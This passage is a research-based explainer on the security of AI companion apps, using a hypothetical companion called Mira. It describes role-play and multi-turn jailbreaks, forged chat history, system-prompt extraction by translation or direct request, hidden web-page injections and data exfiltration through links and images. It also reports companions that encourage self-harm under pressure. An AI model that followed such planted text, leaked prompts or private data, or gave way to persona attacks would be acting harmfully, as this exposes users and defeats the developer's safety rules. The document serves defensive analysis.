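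This evidence is limited because the classifier results come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and none of the tests involved a companion app. The GPT-5 models also did better against fake reasoning in chat than the other three, so progress is possible. The results could still matter for companions. The classifier rated text as less like a system prompt the later it appeared, and adding system markers did not change this. A safety rule that follows a very long character definition may therefore have less influence than its role suggests. Ye and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that an enthusiastic product page containing no commands could make the model itself more enthusiastic and lead it to recommend the product.

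Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a summariser authorised to edit a memory can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite tests in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. If Mira's memory contains only the line "Sam wants Mira to open links without asking", even a perfect model can't tell whether Sam said so, a web page said so, or the software misread a joke. The app would have to record the line's provenance, meaning where the text came from and who wrote it.

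### Building the separation into the model

Another approach is to change the model so that every token carries a label that outsiders can't imitate. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, did this by altering the list of numbers that represents each token. Tokens in instructions keep their usual numbers. For tokens in data, the software takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

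(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation turns a pair (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The word "soup" therefore enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data, and no wording on a web page can undo the rotation. The model still has to learn what the difference means, so the researchers trained it on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with accompanying data, none of which contained attacks.

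The test placed an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction when it was among the real instructions and ignored it when it was in the data. The rotation raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that had ordinary markers and an explanation of which part was which, mostly without making the models less useful.

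Indirect injection also succeeded less often on all four standard test sets. Averaged across models, its success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on the set where the rotation helped most and from 45% to 36% where it helped least. An earlier method, which adds a learned set of numbers to each data token instead of rotating it, barely improved on ordinary markers. So the label's design matters, as does the training that follows. Zverev and colleagues made the label impossible to forge, but the model can still act on text that carries it, whereas a database does not execute the data in a parameterised query as commands.

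The tested models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from another company can't add it. The app must also know in advance which text is data. That is easy for a fetched page but harder for a message in which Sam has pasted someone else's words without quotation marks. Mira's character definition doesn't fit neatly as either data or instructions, because the model should follow its instructions about how she talks but disregard any about safety. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more than two levels of authority, but they left that to future work.

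## What can a user, or the author of a character, override by typing?

Sam cannot delete the developer's safety rule by typing in the chat, only add text to the context that contains it. Sam overrides the rule when that text influences the reply more than the rule does. The same applies to the stranger who wrote Mira's character definition, except that the app puts the stranger's text right beside the rule and resends it with every message.

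How often typed text overrides the app's instructions depends on the model, the wording, and whether the app labels the text correctly. A study of website chatbots found that many did not label it correctly.

### Four ways typed text competes with a rule

A user can claim authority, for example by posing as the developer and announcing that a rule no longer applies. The model can't check who is typing. It should ignore the claim, since a real developer would change the app instructions, not mention it in the chat, but plain statements about who wrote a text do affect models. In the web-page test by Ye and colleagues, 24% of the templates placed around the command stated that a user had written it, but these made up the entire top 5% when the researchers ranked the templates by how strongly the model represented the command as a user's words. The test does not show how well a user can pose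 as a developer.

Role-play lets a user change the scene without disputing the rule. If Sam and Mira are playing two sailors in a story, a refusal looks like breaking character, so the developer's rule conflicts with the developer's instruction to stay in character. Mira's safety rule handles this by telling the model to leave the role-play when the user talks about suicide. If the rule only listed forbidden topics, the model would have to decide whether they were also forbidden in fiction.

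A user can also ask for slightly more with each message. The model's earlier replies are part of the context, so if Mira has agreed six times in a row, the most likely continuation is that she agrees again. She may then agree to a request that the model would have refused at the start.

Finally, typed text can imitate another part of the context, such as a system notice, an earlier reply from the companion or the model's private reasoning. The imitation can be more convincing than the real text. In the fake-reasoning experiment by Ye and colleagues, the classifier put the average probability that the text was the model's own reasoning at 79% for the fakes and 68% for the real reasoning.

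### How well role-play and persuasion work

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that role-play attacks usually succeeded against three open models. They used 1,100 pairs from an existing collection, each consisting of a persona likely to go along with a harmful request and a question for that persona to answer. Given only the question, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With the persona in the system prompt, they did so 65% to 89% of the time.

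To explain this, the researchers looked for a pattern in the numbers inside each model that showed how close it was to its default character, a helpful assistant. They then gave one of the models 275 roles, let it answer a harmless question in each role, then asked a harmful one. The further a role moved the model from the default assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, though the correlation was moderate. The role itself also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

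This is a problem for companion apps, which ask the model to be someone other than an assistant. Playing even a harmless role, such as a retired ship's cook, may move the model away from the character in which its maker trained it to refuse harmful requests. All three models also moved away from that default character, without any attack, when users worked through emotional problems with them.

The newest of those three models came out in 2025, and the strongest models now resist much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed templates, including a well-known type of role-play, worked in 0.2% of attempts or fewer on the two models they were tested on. A single persuasive rewrite of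 the request, which might use role-play, a hypothetical or an appeal to authority, worked more often, succeeding on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.4% to Fable 5 and 7.6% to the newer Fable 5.1. An automated attacker that revised its wording after seeing the replies succeeded on 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8%, respectively.

Fable 5.1 may look slightly weaker than it is compared with Fable 5, because Franco used a newer attacker model against it. Still, a developer can't assume that each new version will resist attacks better than the last. Franco also tested the models without an app's own filters, which would stop some of the attacks. But Franco did not put hostile personas in the system prompt, so the low rates do not show how these models would handle a hostile character definition.

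### Many small steps

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five automated methods for steering a model over several messages. In the two strongest, a second language model writes each user message in response to the target's last reply. The researchers combined parts of both methods and tested the combination on 21 models with 159 harmful requests. It succeeded on 18% of the requests with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99% with Ministral 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. With every downloadable model tested, it succeeded on more than half. Since Character.AI has moved towards open-source models, the results for downloadable models may be more relevant to companion apps than those for the strongest commercial models.

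Such percentages depend heavily on the test. On GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree instead of relying on the method's own judge. Another method fell from 57% to 32% when they restricted its retries and allowed at most ten exchanges. Researchers also choose different requests, model versions and stopping rules, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not directly compare published rates for multi-turn attacks.

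Conversation length alone does not explain the effect. Damianakis and Psounis compared conversations of similar length on four models, some of which escalated step by step towards a harmful request and some of which did not. Conversations without escalation worked about as well as asking outright, whereas escalation worked better on every model. Lu and colleagues found that a model's distance from its default character depended mainly on the user's latest message, not on how far the model was from that character in its previous reply. Gradual change may therefore work mostly by making the last request look like a natural next step, and less by weakening the model's resistance over time.

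*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing companions, using 1,300 combinations of a simulated user, a matching companion and a situation. The simulated user pressed for a particular kind of harmful behaviour, such as manipulation, control or encouragement of self-harm. The companion ended up behaving that way in 9.8% of one-turn chats, 19.7% of three-turn chats, 25.1% of five-turn chats and 28.1% of seven-turn chats. Of the seven-turn chats that went wrong, 84% did so after the first reply. At seven turns, failure rates ranged from 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 58% for Qwen3-32B.

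A longer chat gives a model more chances to fail, so some of that rise would happen even if the pressure had no cumulative effect. The models also received only a character description and the conversation, with no safety rule from a developer. Liao and colleagues therefore measured how models behave in character under pressure, which is close to what the developer of a companion app needs to know, but not how often users defeat an app's instructions.

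Companions also give harmful replies when nobody is trying to override anything. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the real Replika app with simulated users who had conditions such as depression and eating disorders. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, often because the app echoed or normalised what the user had said. A developer who finds a bad reply late in a long chat therefore can't conclude from the reply alone that the user overrode a rule.

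### Forged history in website chatbots

All the techniques so far leave the text correctly labelled "user". Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, found a fault that let visitors change the label. They studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a ready-made chatbot. The plugins appeared on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the web and on 17,474 by April 2025. Like many companion apps, the plugins assemble a system prompt, a conversation history and a new message for a rented model, though none is a companion app and most such chatbots answer customers' questions.

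The model keeps no record of a conversation, so the plugin has to store it between messages. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, left this to the visitor's browser. With each new message, the browser sent back the earlier conversation, including the role of every message. These plugins then passed all of it to the model without checking that the earlier messages were genuine.

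A visitor who altered this data as it was sent could forge the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also add system messages. The real system prompt remained, but the model also received a second set of instructions that appeared to come from the developer. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the control panel where website owners read their chat logs.

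This is worse than typing something that looks like a system message, because the app itself attaches the real system label to the visitor's words, so the model cannot use the label to detect the forgery. Model makers train their models to resist users who contradict the system prompt, but in those training examples the user's text has the user label. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing this label takes the attack outside what that training covered.

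To measure the effect, the researchers built a chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles and tested it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one task, the attacker tried to make the chatbot write computer code. In another, the attacker tried to make it use a tool meant for routine notifications to post a link of the attacker's choosing in a company-wide channel. The researchers ran every combination ten times. The table shows average success rates for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted extra system messages.

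| Attacker's aim | What the shop's instructions said | Typed as the visitor | Forged as the chatbot | Forged as the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get code written | No strict limits | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Get code written | Stick to the assigned role | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Get code written | Stick to the role and never write code | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Post a link to all staff | No strict limits | 2% | 4% | 30% |
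| Post a link to all staff | Stick to the assigned role | 0% | 34% | 40% |
| Post a link to all staff | Stick to the role and never write code | 2% | 36% | 60% |

Stricter instructions made it harder to get code but didn't protect the notification tool. Google's models posted the link in every or nearly every run, even when the attacker typed as an ordinary visitor. Overall, Kaya and colleagues report that forging the history made attackers three to eight times as successful at getting unintended behaviour such as code. On 300 live websites, it also raised the success rate for extracting hidden prompts from 1% to about 55%. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be less likely to follow strange instructions, but the label still doesn't distinguish a forged system message from a real one.

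The usual fix is to keep the history on the server and accept only the new message from the browser, always labeled "user". If the browser has to hold the history, the server can sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any message whose signature doesn't match. Kaya and colleagues warned the developers in October 2024, and by December the most widely used plugin had moved message handling to its server. The developer of the second most used plugin replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but is still vulnerable. The other six plugins still had the fault when the study came out.

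The results do not show how many companion apps share this fault. An app that lets Sam continue a chat on a second device probably keeps a copy on its server, but it could still accept whatever version the phone sends. Some role-play programs let users connect any model to their own characters and settings. Users who write all the instructions themselves have only the model maker's rules to override, because the app's developer has set none.

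### Characters written by strangers

The platform lets the author of a shared character write part of the prompt, so they don't need to forge anything. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, reports more than 10 million user-made characters. New characters are public unless the creator changes the setting, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the same platform.

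The platform screens creators' text with a basic keyword filter that blocks slurs and profanity. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* nevertheless documents a character described as a paedophile, which the researchers reported to the company. A keyword filter would be even less useful against an instruction to ignore the app's rules, because an author can write one using only polite, ordinary words.

Two experiments suggest how much such text could influence a model. Lu and colleagues put their harmful personas in the system prompt, where Mira's app puts her character definition. Kaya and colleagues tested a customer review containing an instruction to search for a competitor's products and show the results. When the shop's own instructions set no strict limits, the models followed the review's instruction in 41% of runs if the app had added the review to the end of the system prompt, but in 13% if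 the same text arrived as a tool result. Seven of the 17 plugins sent text from the website, including any customer reviews, in the system role.

A hostile definition could therefore probably weaken an app's rules, but none of these studies tested one on a live companion platform. A platform might put definitions in a less trusted position or check the model's replies separately. The character's author also can't normally see other people's chats, so unlike a user, they have to write their text in advance and can't adjust it when the model refuses. But they could practise on their own copy of the character first.

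Hostile text would be harder to find in a lorebook, the background material that an author can attach to a character, because role-play software typically inserts an entry into the context only when a keyword appears in the chat. For example, an entry about Mira's old ship might be inserted when Sam mentions the sea. If an author attached a hostile instruction to a common word such as "sister", a moderator who tried out the character without using that word would see nothing wrong. This attack is inferred from how lorebooks work, and researchers have not documented it.

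Sam has little defence against any of this. Sam can tell Mira to stop doing something, but if the platform trims long chats, as Character.AI does, the stranger's line would still be in the context after Sam's request had been trimmed.

### Do users only affect their own chats?

If Sam talks Mira into swearing or telling a darker story, nobody else has to read it, and strict enforcement would spoil role-play for the many adults who want such content. This is a good objection to strictly enforcing rules about tone and taste, and a developer could avoid most of these conflicts by turning such rules into settings.

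The objection is much weaker for a rule that protects the user, such as Mira's suicide rule. Children are the clearest case, because they can't be expected to judge what they are giving up. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Character.AI is particularly enticing to young users, and there is anecdotal evidence that they still get access. A child who types a false age is making a claim of authority, which the model can judge only by the child's words.

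Anyone who picks up Sam's phone types with Sam's authority, and any scene they set up stays in the chat history and shapes Mira's later replies to Sam. In a group chat, one person's attempt to change the companion affects what everyone else reads. Both risks follow from the way apps build the context, but no one has measured how often either occurs.

Developers pay for the model's work, so they lose money when people use a companion for something else. Kaya and colleagues found that 97% of the website prompts they extracted included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's purpose. They also cite cases of criminals hijacking companies' language models and reselling access. Users can also harm other people by using the output outside the app. Franco obtained harmful answers that included help with ransomware and phishing.

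The objection does not apply to published characters. Mira's author is not a party to Sam's chat, and Sam never agreed to let a stranger change the safety rule. If the app loads the latest version of the definition for every message, one edit by the author would affect everyone who talks to Mira, including people who chose her before the edit.

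## How do hidden prompts get out, and does it matter?

Users may be able to get Mira to repeat a rule even when they can't get her to break it. Getting a model to reveal an app's hidden instructions is called prompt extraction, and it has worked on most of the models and apps researchers have tested.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

The model reads the app's instructions every time it replies, so the text is always available to copy. Copying is a basic skill of language models, which need it to quote a user or correct a paragraph. Much of this copying depends on attention heads, the components that control how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to repeat the token that followed it.

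In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues studied small models that sometimes repeat a user's message instead of answering it. When they forced replies to begin with the first five tokens of messages that had not triggered this behaviour, two of the models copied at least 40% of the message in about four runs out of ten. In one of those two, switching off 16 attention heads involved in copying cut spontaneous repetition from 5% to zero, while switching off 16 random heads barely changed it. Hidden prompts seem to leak in a similar way. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) found that a few attention heads connected a prompt to its leaked copy, and that these heads stayed the same when the prompt changed.

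Once a reply starts with the opening words of the prompt, then, the rest tends to follow. An instruction never to reveal the prompt has to take effect before that happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* measured how much influence such an instruction has, using three small open models:

defence share = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(request))

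Here A is the average attention that the reply's tokens give to the secrecy instruction or to the user's request. The share tended to be lower in successful extractions than in failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply. The researchers attribute this to the request being closer in meaning to what the model is about to write, which gives the request's tokens slightly higher scores. The exponential function that turns scores into attention then enlarges the difference. The pattern does not prove that low attention causes the leak.

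### Ways of getting a prompt out

The simplest way to get a hidden prompt is to ask the model for it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told Claude Code that they wanted to compare its system prompt with those of its subagents, the helper models it directs. Claude Code disclosed its own prompt, which was almost 7,000 tokens long. The subagents refused the same request but disclosed their prompts after the researchers had Claude Code try a more persuasive approach.

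Other requests disguise disclosure as an ordinary task, such as translating the instructions, summarising them or filling in a template that has a gap for them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) classes templates and forced repetition as implicit attempts, as opposed to explicit requests for the system prompt. A model that refuses to reveal its instructions may still translate them, and the translation can get past a filter that searches replies for the prompt's English wording. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted Bing Chat's prompt in Japanese and translated it back.

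An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt without asking about it, by collecting many ordinary answers and having another model infer which instructions would produce them. This usually recovers the gist and loses details. In one example from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), the reconstruction reproduced a survey question almost word for word but dropped "Yes" from the possible answers. Long prompts are much harder to reconstruct. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method, tested on 150 system prompts, recovered only 0.3% of their key terms. A companion's personality may be easier to reconstruct than its rules, since the character is meant to show in every reply.

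### How often extraction succeeds

The broadest test covers 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with instructions never to reveal it in any form, including translation. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code, and succeeded with 296 models. Another 17 could not be tested, for instance because they only produced audio.

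Asking for a French translation of the instructions got 116 models to leak them, and asking for a simpler English version that kept the code intact worked on 67 more. French came first in the test, so these numbers don't show that it works better than other languages. Several of the models that leaked were tuned for role-play, such as MythoMax and Euryale, which matters for companion apps built on open models.

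The other 50 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did not reveal the code. After exhausting the easier methods, the researchers spent about 2,700 more conversations on the hardest models and got only one more code. In 2023, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models leaked slightly more often. The newest models seem better at keeping a secret, though an untried method might still work on them. Models might also guard a password or a medical record more carefully than a code with no stated purpose.

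Results from real apps are no better. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* reports tests of 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe. Between 81% and 93.5% of the apps on each platform leaked their prompts. About 52% of the leaking apps had an instruction against disclosure, so such instructions often fail. Measuring how much they help would also require the percentage for apps that didn't leak.

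Controlled tests give a better idea of how well secrecy instructions work, though their results differ. Zheng and colleagues tried to extract known prompts from four leading models of the time and scored how closely the results matched in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. A simple "do not reveal" instruction lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.68, though the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A long instruction that described known extraction techniques and how to respond to them lowered the average to 0.59. Li and colleagues found a larger effect on GPT-4o. Their own extraction method recovered 50% of key terms without a secrecy instruction and 15% with one, but they had not adapted the method to get round the instruction, as a determined attacker would. A developer can reasonably include a secrecy instruction to deter casual requests, but not to protect anything valuable.

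### Is the extracted prompt real?

A model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones, and an outsider normally has no copy of the real prompt to check them against.

Researchers can check whether an extracted prompt is real by extracting it repeatedly and comparing the results, since invented prompts should vary more than copies. Zhang and colleagues made 105 differently worded requests for most prompts and trained a second model to judge each result by comparing it with the others. When this model was at least 90% confident, it was usually right. In the study of 1,200 apps, researchers asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leak. For the other apps, they required at least seven of ten repetitions to agree in meaning and two researchers to confirm the leak independently. Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by planting their own secret, a random code that no model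 could guess.

Agreement between results can still mislead, as JustAsk shows. This system, built by Zheng and colleagues, uses a code agent that chooses among 28 extraction techniques and learns which ones work on each target. They gave it up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models and counted a success when its results agreed closely enough. By that measure it succeeded on all 41, and for 33 of them it needed only a single request for the model to describe itself.

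But only 2% of the extracted prompts were verbatim. Another 29% contained specific rules, and 68% consisted of little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of them never gave the right one however the agent asked. A model can consistently repeat a false statement that it learned in training rather than read in a prompt. The 100% success rate therefore means that every model described itself consistently, but it doesn't show that 41 hidden prompts leaked.

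JustAsk did well where the researchers could compare its results with the original. Its version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one published by xAI, Grok's maker. Its version of a prompt for one of Claude Code's subagents scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered from the program's files.

Even comparing an extracted prompt with the original can mislead if the score counts shared words. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that told the agent to refuse scored 59 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a reworded version with the right meaning scored less than 3. In a companion app's prompt, a similar reversal could turn a rule against making users feel guilty for leaving into one that encourages it. Anyone who accuses a developer on the basis of an extracted prompt needs to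 check the exact words.

### The Grok personas

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several characters, including a doctor, a therapist, a "crazy conspiracist" and Ani, Grok's main romantic companion. The conspiracist's prompt told the model to say extremely crazy things and to keep "the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* described the conspiracist as a prototype, whereas Ani was already available.

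The website itself exposed the prompts, so nobody needed prompt injection to get them. The leak would have happened even if Grok had refused every attempt to extract them. Ordinary web engineering prevents this kind of leak by keeping the prompts on the server and sending the browser only what it needs to display.

Prompts found on the company's own site are also better evidence than prompts obtained in a chat, which the model may have invented. They don't show how closely the model followed each prompt, or whether every persona reached users.

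### Should prompts be secret?

The clearest harm comes from prompts that contain working credentials. In the study of 1,200 apps, 1.6% of the leaking apps exposed secrets such as access keys to paid services. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, where anyone who extracted it could run up charges. Another 2.9% revealed the developer's personal details, sometimes including a home address.

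A leaked prompt can also help someone plan another attack. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance, since an attacker who learns that a prompt permits detailed answers in an "educational context" knows to fake that context. Mira's safety rule could similarly show a user which subjects trigger the crisis line, and therefore which words to avoid.

Li and colleagues tried to measure this advantage. A prompt injection against GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time on its own and 77% when it included a prompt extracted by their method. However, the version with the extracted prompt was also worded differently. The reconstruction method that had recovered almost none of the key terms still raised the success rate to 41%, so a good part of the increase probably came from the new wording or the added text rather than from knowledge of the rules.

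Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their prompts secret. A competitor who has the prompt can copy much of how an app behaves, and if the app is a simple wrapper around an existing model, the prompt may be most of what the developer has made.

The argument for openness starts with how often secrecy fails. Serpa and colleagues point out that OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as secret or rely on it for security. Some companies already publish theirs. xAI put Grok's system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a version of Claude 3's was public by March 2024. If releasing a prompt would do damage, the developer should move the dangerous part elsewhere. Keys should be kept on the server, and important limits should be enforced in code that the model can't override.

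A determined attacker can extract most prompts, so secrecy mainly hides them from people who are unlikely to try, such as someone choosing a companion or a parent looking at a child's app. These people have good reason to know whether the developer has told the character to prolong conversations or discourage goodbyes. Publishing the prompt would let them check, and journalists would no longer have to prove that an extracted version is real.

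A published prompt is still only partial evidence of how a companion behaves. The model's training also affects its behaviour, and an app can change its instructions from one message to the next, so researchers would need to test the app as well. These limits reduce what the public can learn from disclosure, but they don't make disclosure more dangerous. For a companion's rules and personality, the case for openness is stronger than the case for secrecy, provided that the developer first removes anything that could give someone access to a system.

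### What Mira's developer could publish

The developer could publish Mira's app instructions, including the safety rule. Some users might use the rule's wording to avoid the crisis line, but they could work out roughly how to do that by experimenting, and other users would learn what happens if they mention suicide. The character definition contains nothing that needs protection for security reasons, but another user wrote it, so the developer should ask that user before publishing it.

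Sam's profile and memories are private, but Mira's app puts them in the same system block as the rules. A request to translate "the instructions" could therefore return the text about Sam's panic attacks along with the text about the ship's cook. Willison described a similar arrangement in Grok in 2024, when its system prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. Sam would learn nothing new from making the request, but if Ana borrows the phone, she may read something Sam has not told her. A web page that got the model to send the text elsewhere could expose it to a stranger.

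The peanut allergy has to be in the context because Mira needs it to answer the question about noodles. The panic attacks aren't relevant to a conversation about a recipe, so the app should not have retrieved them. Keeping them out protects Sam even if the model later repeats everything in its context.

Suppose the developer had also pasted an access key for the service that fetches web pages into the instructions. The model doesn't need the key, because it only has to provide the link, and the app can add the key when it runs the request on the server. A developer who finds a key in an old version of the instructions should cancel the key as well as delete it, because anyone who extracted the prompt earlier would otherwise still have a working copy.

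## How can a web page steer a companion and carry private chats away?

Someone who borrows Sam's phone can ask Mira about Sam and read her answer on the screen, but the owner of a web page can't see the chat. To steal anything from it, the owner has to get the model to act on the page's text, and the app then has to send the result outside the conversation.

### From a recipe to a request

Suppose the food blogger has added a line to the recipe page in white letters on a white background, so Sam can't see it. In that line, the blogger asks any AI that reads the page to open a second address on the same site and include what it knows about the reader.

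Sam shares the link and asks whether the noodles would suit Friday's dinner. The model writes a request to the app's page-reading tool, and the app downloads the page. A browser would use the page's code to display it, and the white line would be invisible. Many page-reading tools instead strip out the code and keep the words, so the hidden line looks like any other line of the recipe.

The app adds this text, including the blogger's line, to the context alongside Sam's question and the memory of Sam's panic attacks, then runs the model again. If the model treats the line as part of a web page, it answers the question about noodles. If it treats the line as a request, it calls the page-reading tool again, using the blogger's second address with the memory written into it. The app handles this like any other request to open a link. The model then runs once more and writes a sensible reply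 about tahini, so Sam has no reason to suspect anything.

The format in which an app gives a web page to its model affects how often the model follows an injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different injections from live websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's code, 1.1% with a snapshot that preserved the page's structure, and 0.2% with the server's complete response. The researchers think the richer formats help because they preserve clues that a line is hidden. But some of the difference comes from runs that produced no usable answer. The complete responses were often too long for the models, and 26% of those runs ended in an error.

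Small models that received plain text did worst, at 8%. A developer who runs a small open model to save money and strips pages down to plain text would have this setup. In six runs, a model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

A determined attacker would probably achieve higher rates than these, because the sample consisted of whatever people had left on their websites, and most of that was crude. But the models only had to write a summary, so the test doesn't show how often a complete app would go on to open a link or send a message.

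### Steering without stealing

An injection that only changes Mira's replies doesn't need a way to send data out of the chat. Google searched a web archive for injections and reported in April 2026 that it had found a page with invisible text telling AI agents to change their conversational tone. Google classed this as a harmless prank, which it is for an assistant that summarises a page and moves on. But tone is much of why people use a companion app, and the page may stay in the conversation history for many messages, so Sam might get cold replies from Mira all evening and not know why.

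Other pages in Google's search tried to make assistants recommend one business over its rivals. A planted instruction can also put the attacker's link in the reply. VPNCentral's *ChatGPhish Attack Turns Web Pages Into Phishing Payloads Inside ChatGPT Summaries* describes how the security company Permiso did this with ChatGPT's summaries of web pages. The link comes without the odd sender's address that might give away a phishing email. In a companion app, the link would look like a recommendation from someone Sam has talked to for months.

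### What can carry the text in

A web page is only one way for a stranger's words to reach a companion. Companion apps already advertise the features in the last column, except for pre-filled links.

| Carrier | Who can write it | Feature that lets it in |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and often commenters and reviewers | Opening links (Nomi) or general internet access (Replika) |
| Email | Anyone who knows the user's address | Searching and reading mail (Sesame) |
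| Calendar entry | Anyone whose invitation reaches the calendar | Reading the calendar (Sesame) |
| Image | Whoever made the picture, or wrote on something in view of the camera | Photos (Nomi) and video calls (Replika) |
| Pre-filled link | Whoever made the link | Links that open the app with a message already in the box |
| Another service's reply | The company that runs the service | Connected apps (Replika and Sesame) |

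A pre-filled link can deliver a stranger's text as the user's own message. If the app sends the text as soon as the link opens, the model receives it with the role "user" and is likely to follow it. Apps that don't accept such links don't have this problem.

Email gives an attacker the most choice, since the sender picks the victim and the wording. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports an attack that used no hidden text and misled a summariser with an invented exchange of messages. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that some indirect prompt injections may work without any input from the user. In a companion app, that could happen if the character reads the day's mail to start a conversation about it.

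In 2024 Johann Rehberger got Grok to follow instructions in a malicious picture, and the user's chat messages and IP address, which identifies an internet connection, ended up on his server. Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, reports that three consenting Grok users reproduced the leak on the first try. Because Grok's instructions included the user's name, handle and region, an attacker could always get at least those details and could also target particular people. Willison's piece, also titled *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, reproduces examples in which the planted text does one thing to a user with a certain name and another to users in a certain country. Mira's app also puts Sam's name in the system block, so a web page could carry instructions that take effect only for Sam.

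Even a service the user has good reason to trust can send an injection. In December 2026 a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power, was answering some requests from its official command-line tool with instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the reply asked the agent for the user's login name, email address and IP address, and for the agent's task and instructions. Alibaba Cloud admitted this, described it as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. No evidence has emerged that any agent complied.

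### How the data gets out

A web address can carry information as well as point to a page. For example, a search site puts the search terms at the end of the address, where its server reads them. If a model writes Sam's secret at the end of an address on the blogger's site, anything that opens the address sends the secret to the blogger.

Sam could open the web address by clicking a link in Mira's reply, which might have an innocent label such as "full recipe". Images are worse because no one has to click. If the app displays images in replies, it fetches each one as soon as the reply appears, and the request for the image includes the secret. Fetching link previews would have the same effect. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison calls the image version a classic and gives the example of GitLab Duo, a programming assistant. Omer Mayraz showed that an attacker could steal private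 source code from it.

The model can also open the address itself with its page-reading tool, as Mira does in the example, or put the data in something it writes for other people, such as an email or a public post. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated a leak through a public post on GitHub. They left a request in a public discussion, and the user asked Claude to look at the discussions there. Claude then proposed a change to a public page, and the change included the names of the user's private projects.

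Developers who try to block these exits often miss one. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs reported in January 2025, got through several defences. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, so the researchers wrote their email as if to a human reader and never mentioned AI. They also gave it headings on likely topics, such as leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it when an employee asked about them. Microsoft allowed Copilot's replies to link only to approved sites, but overlooked less common ways of writing links and images. The approved image sources also included a Microsoft Teams address that would forward a request to any other server. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by June 2025.

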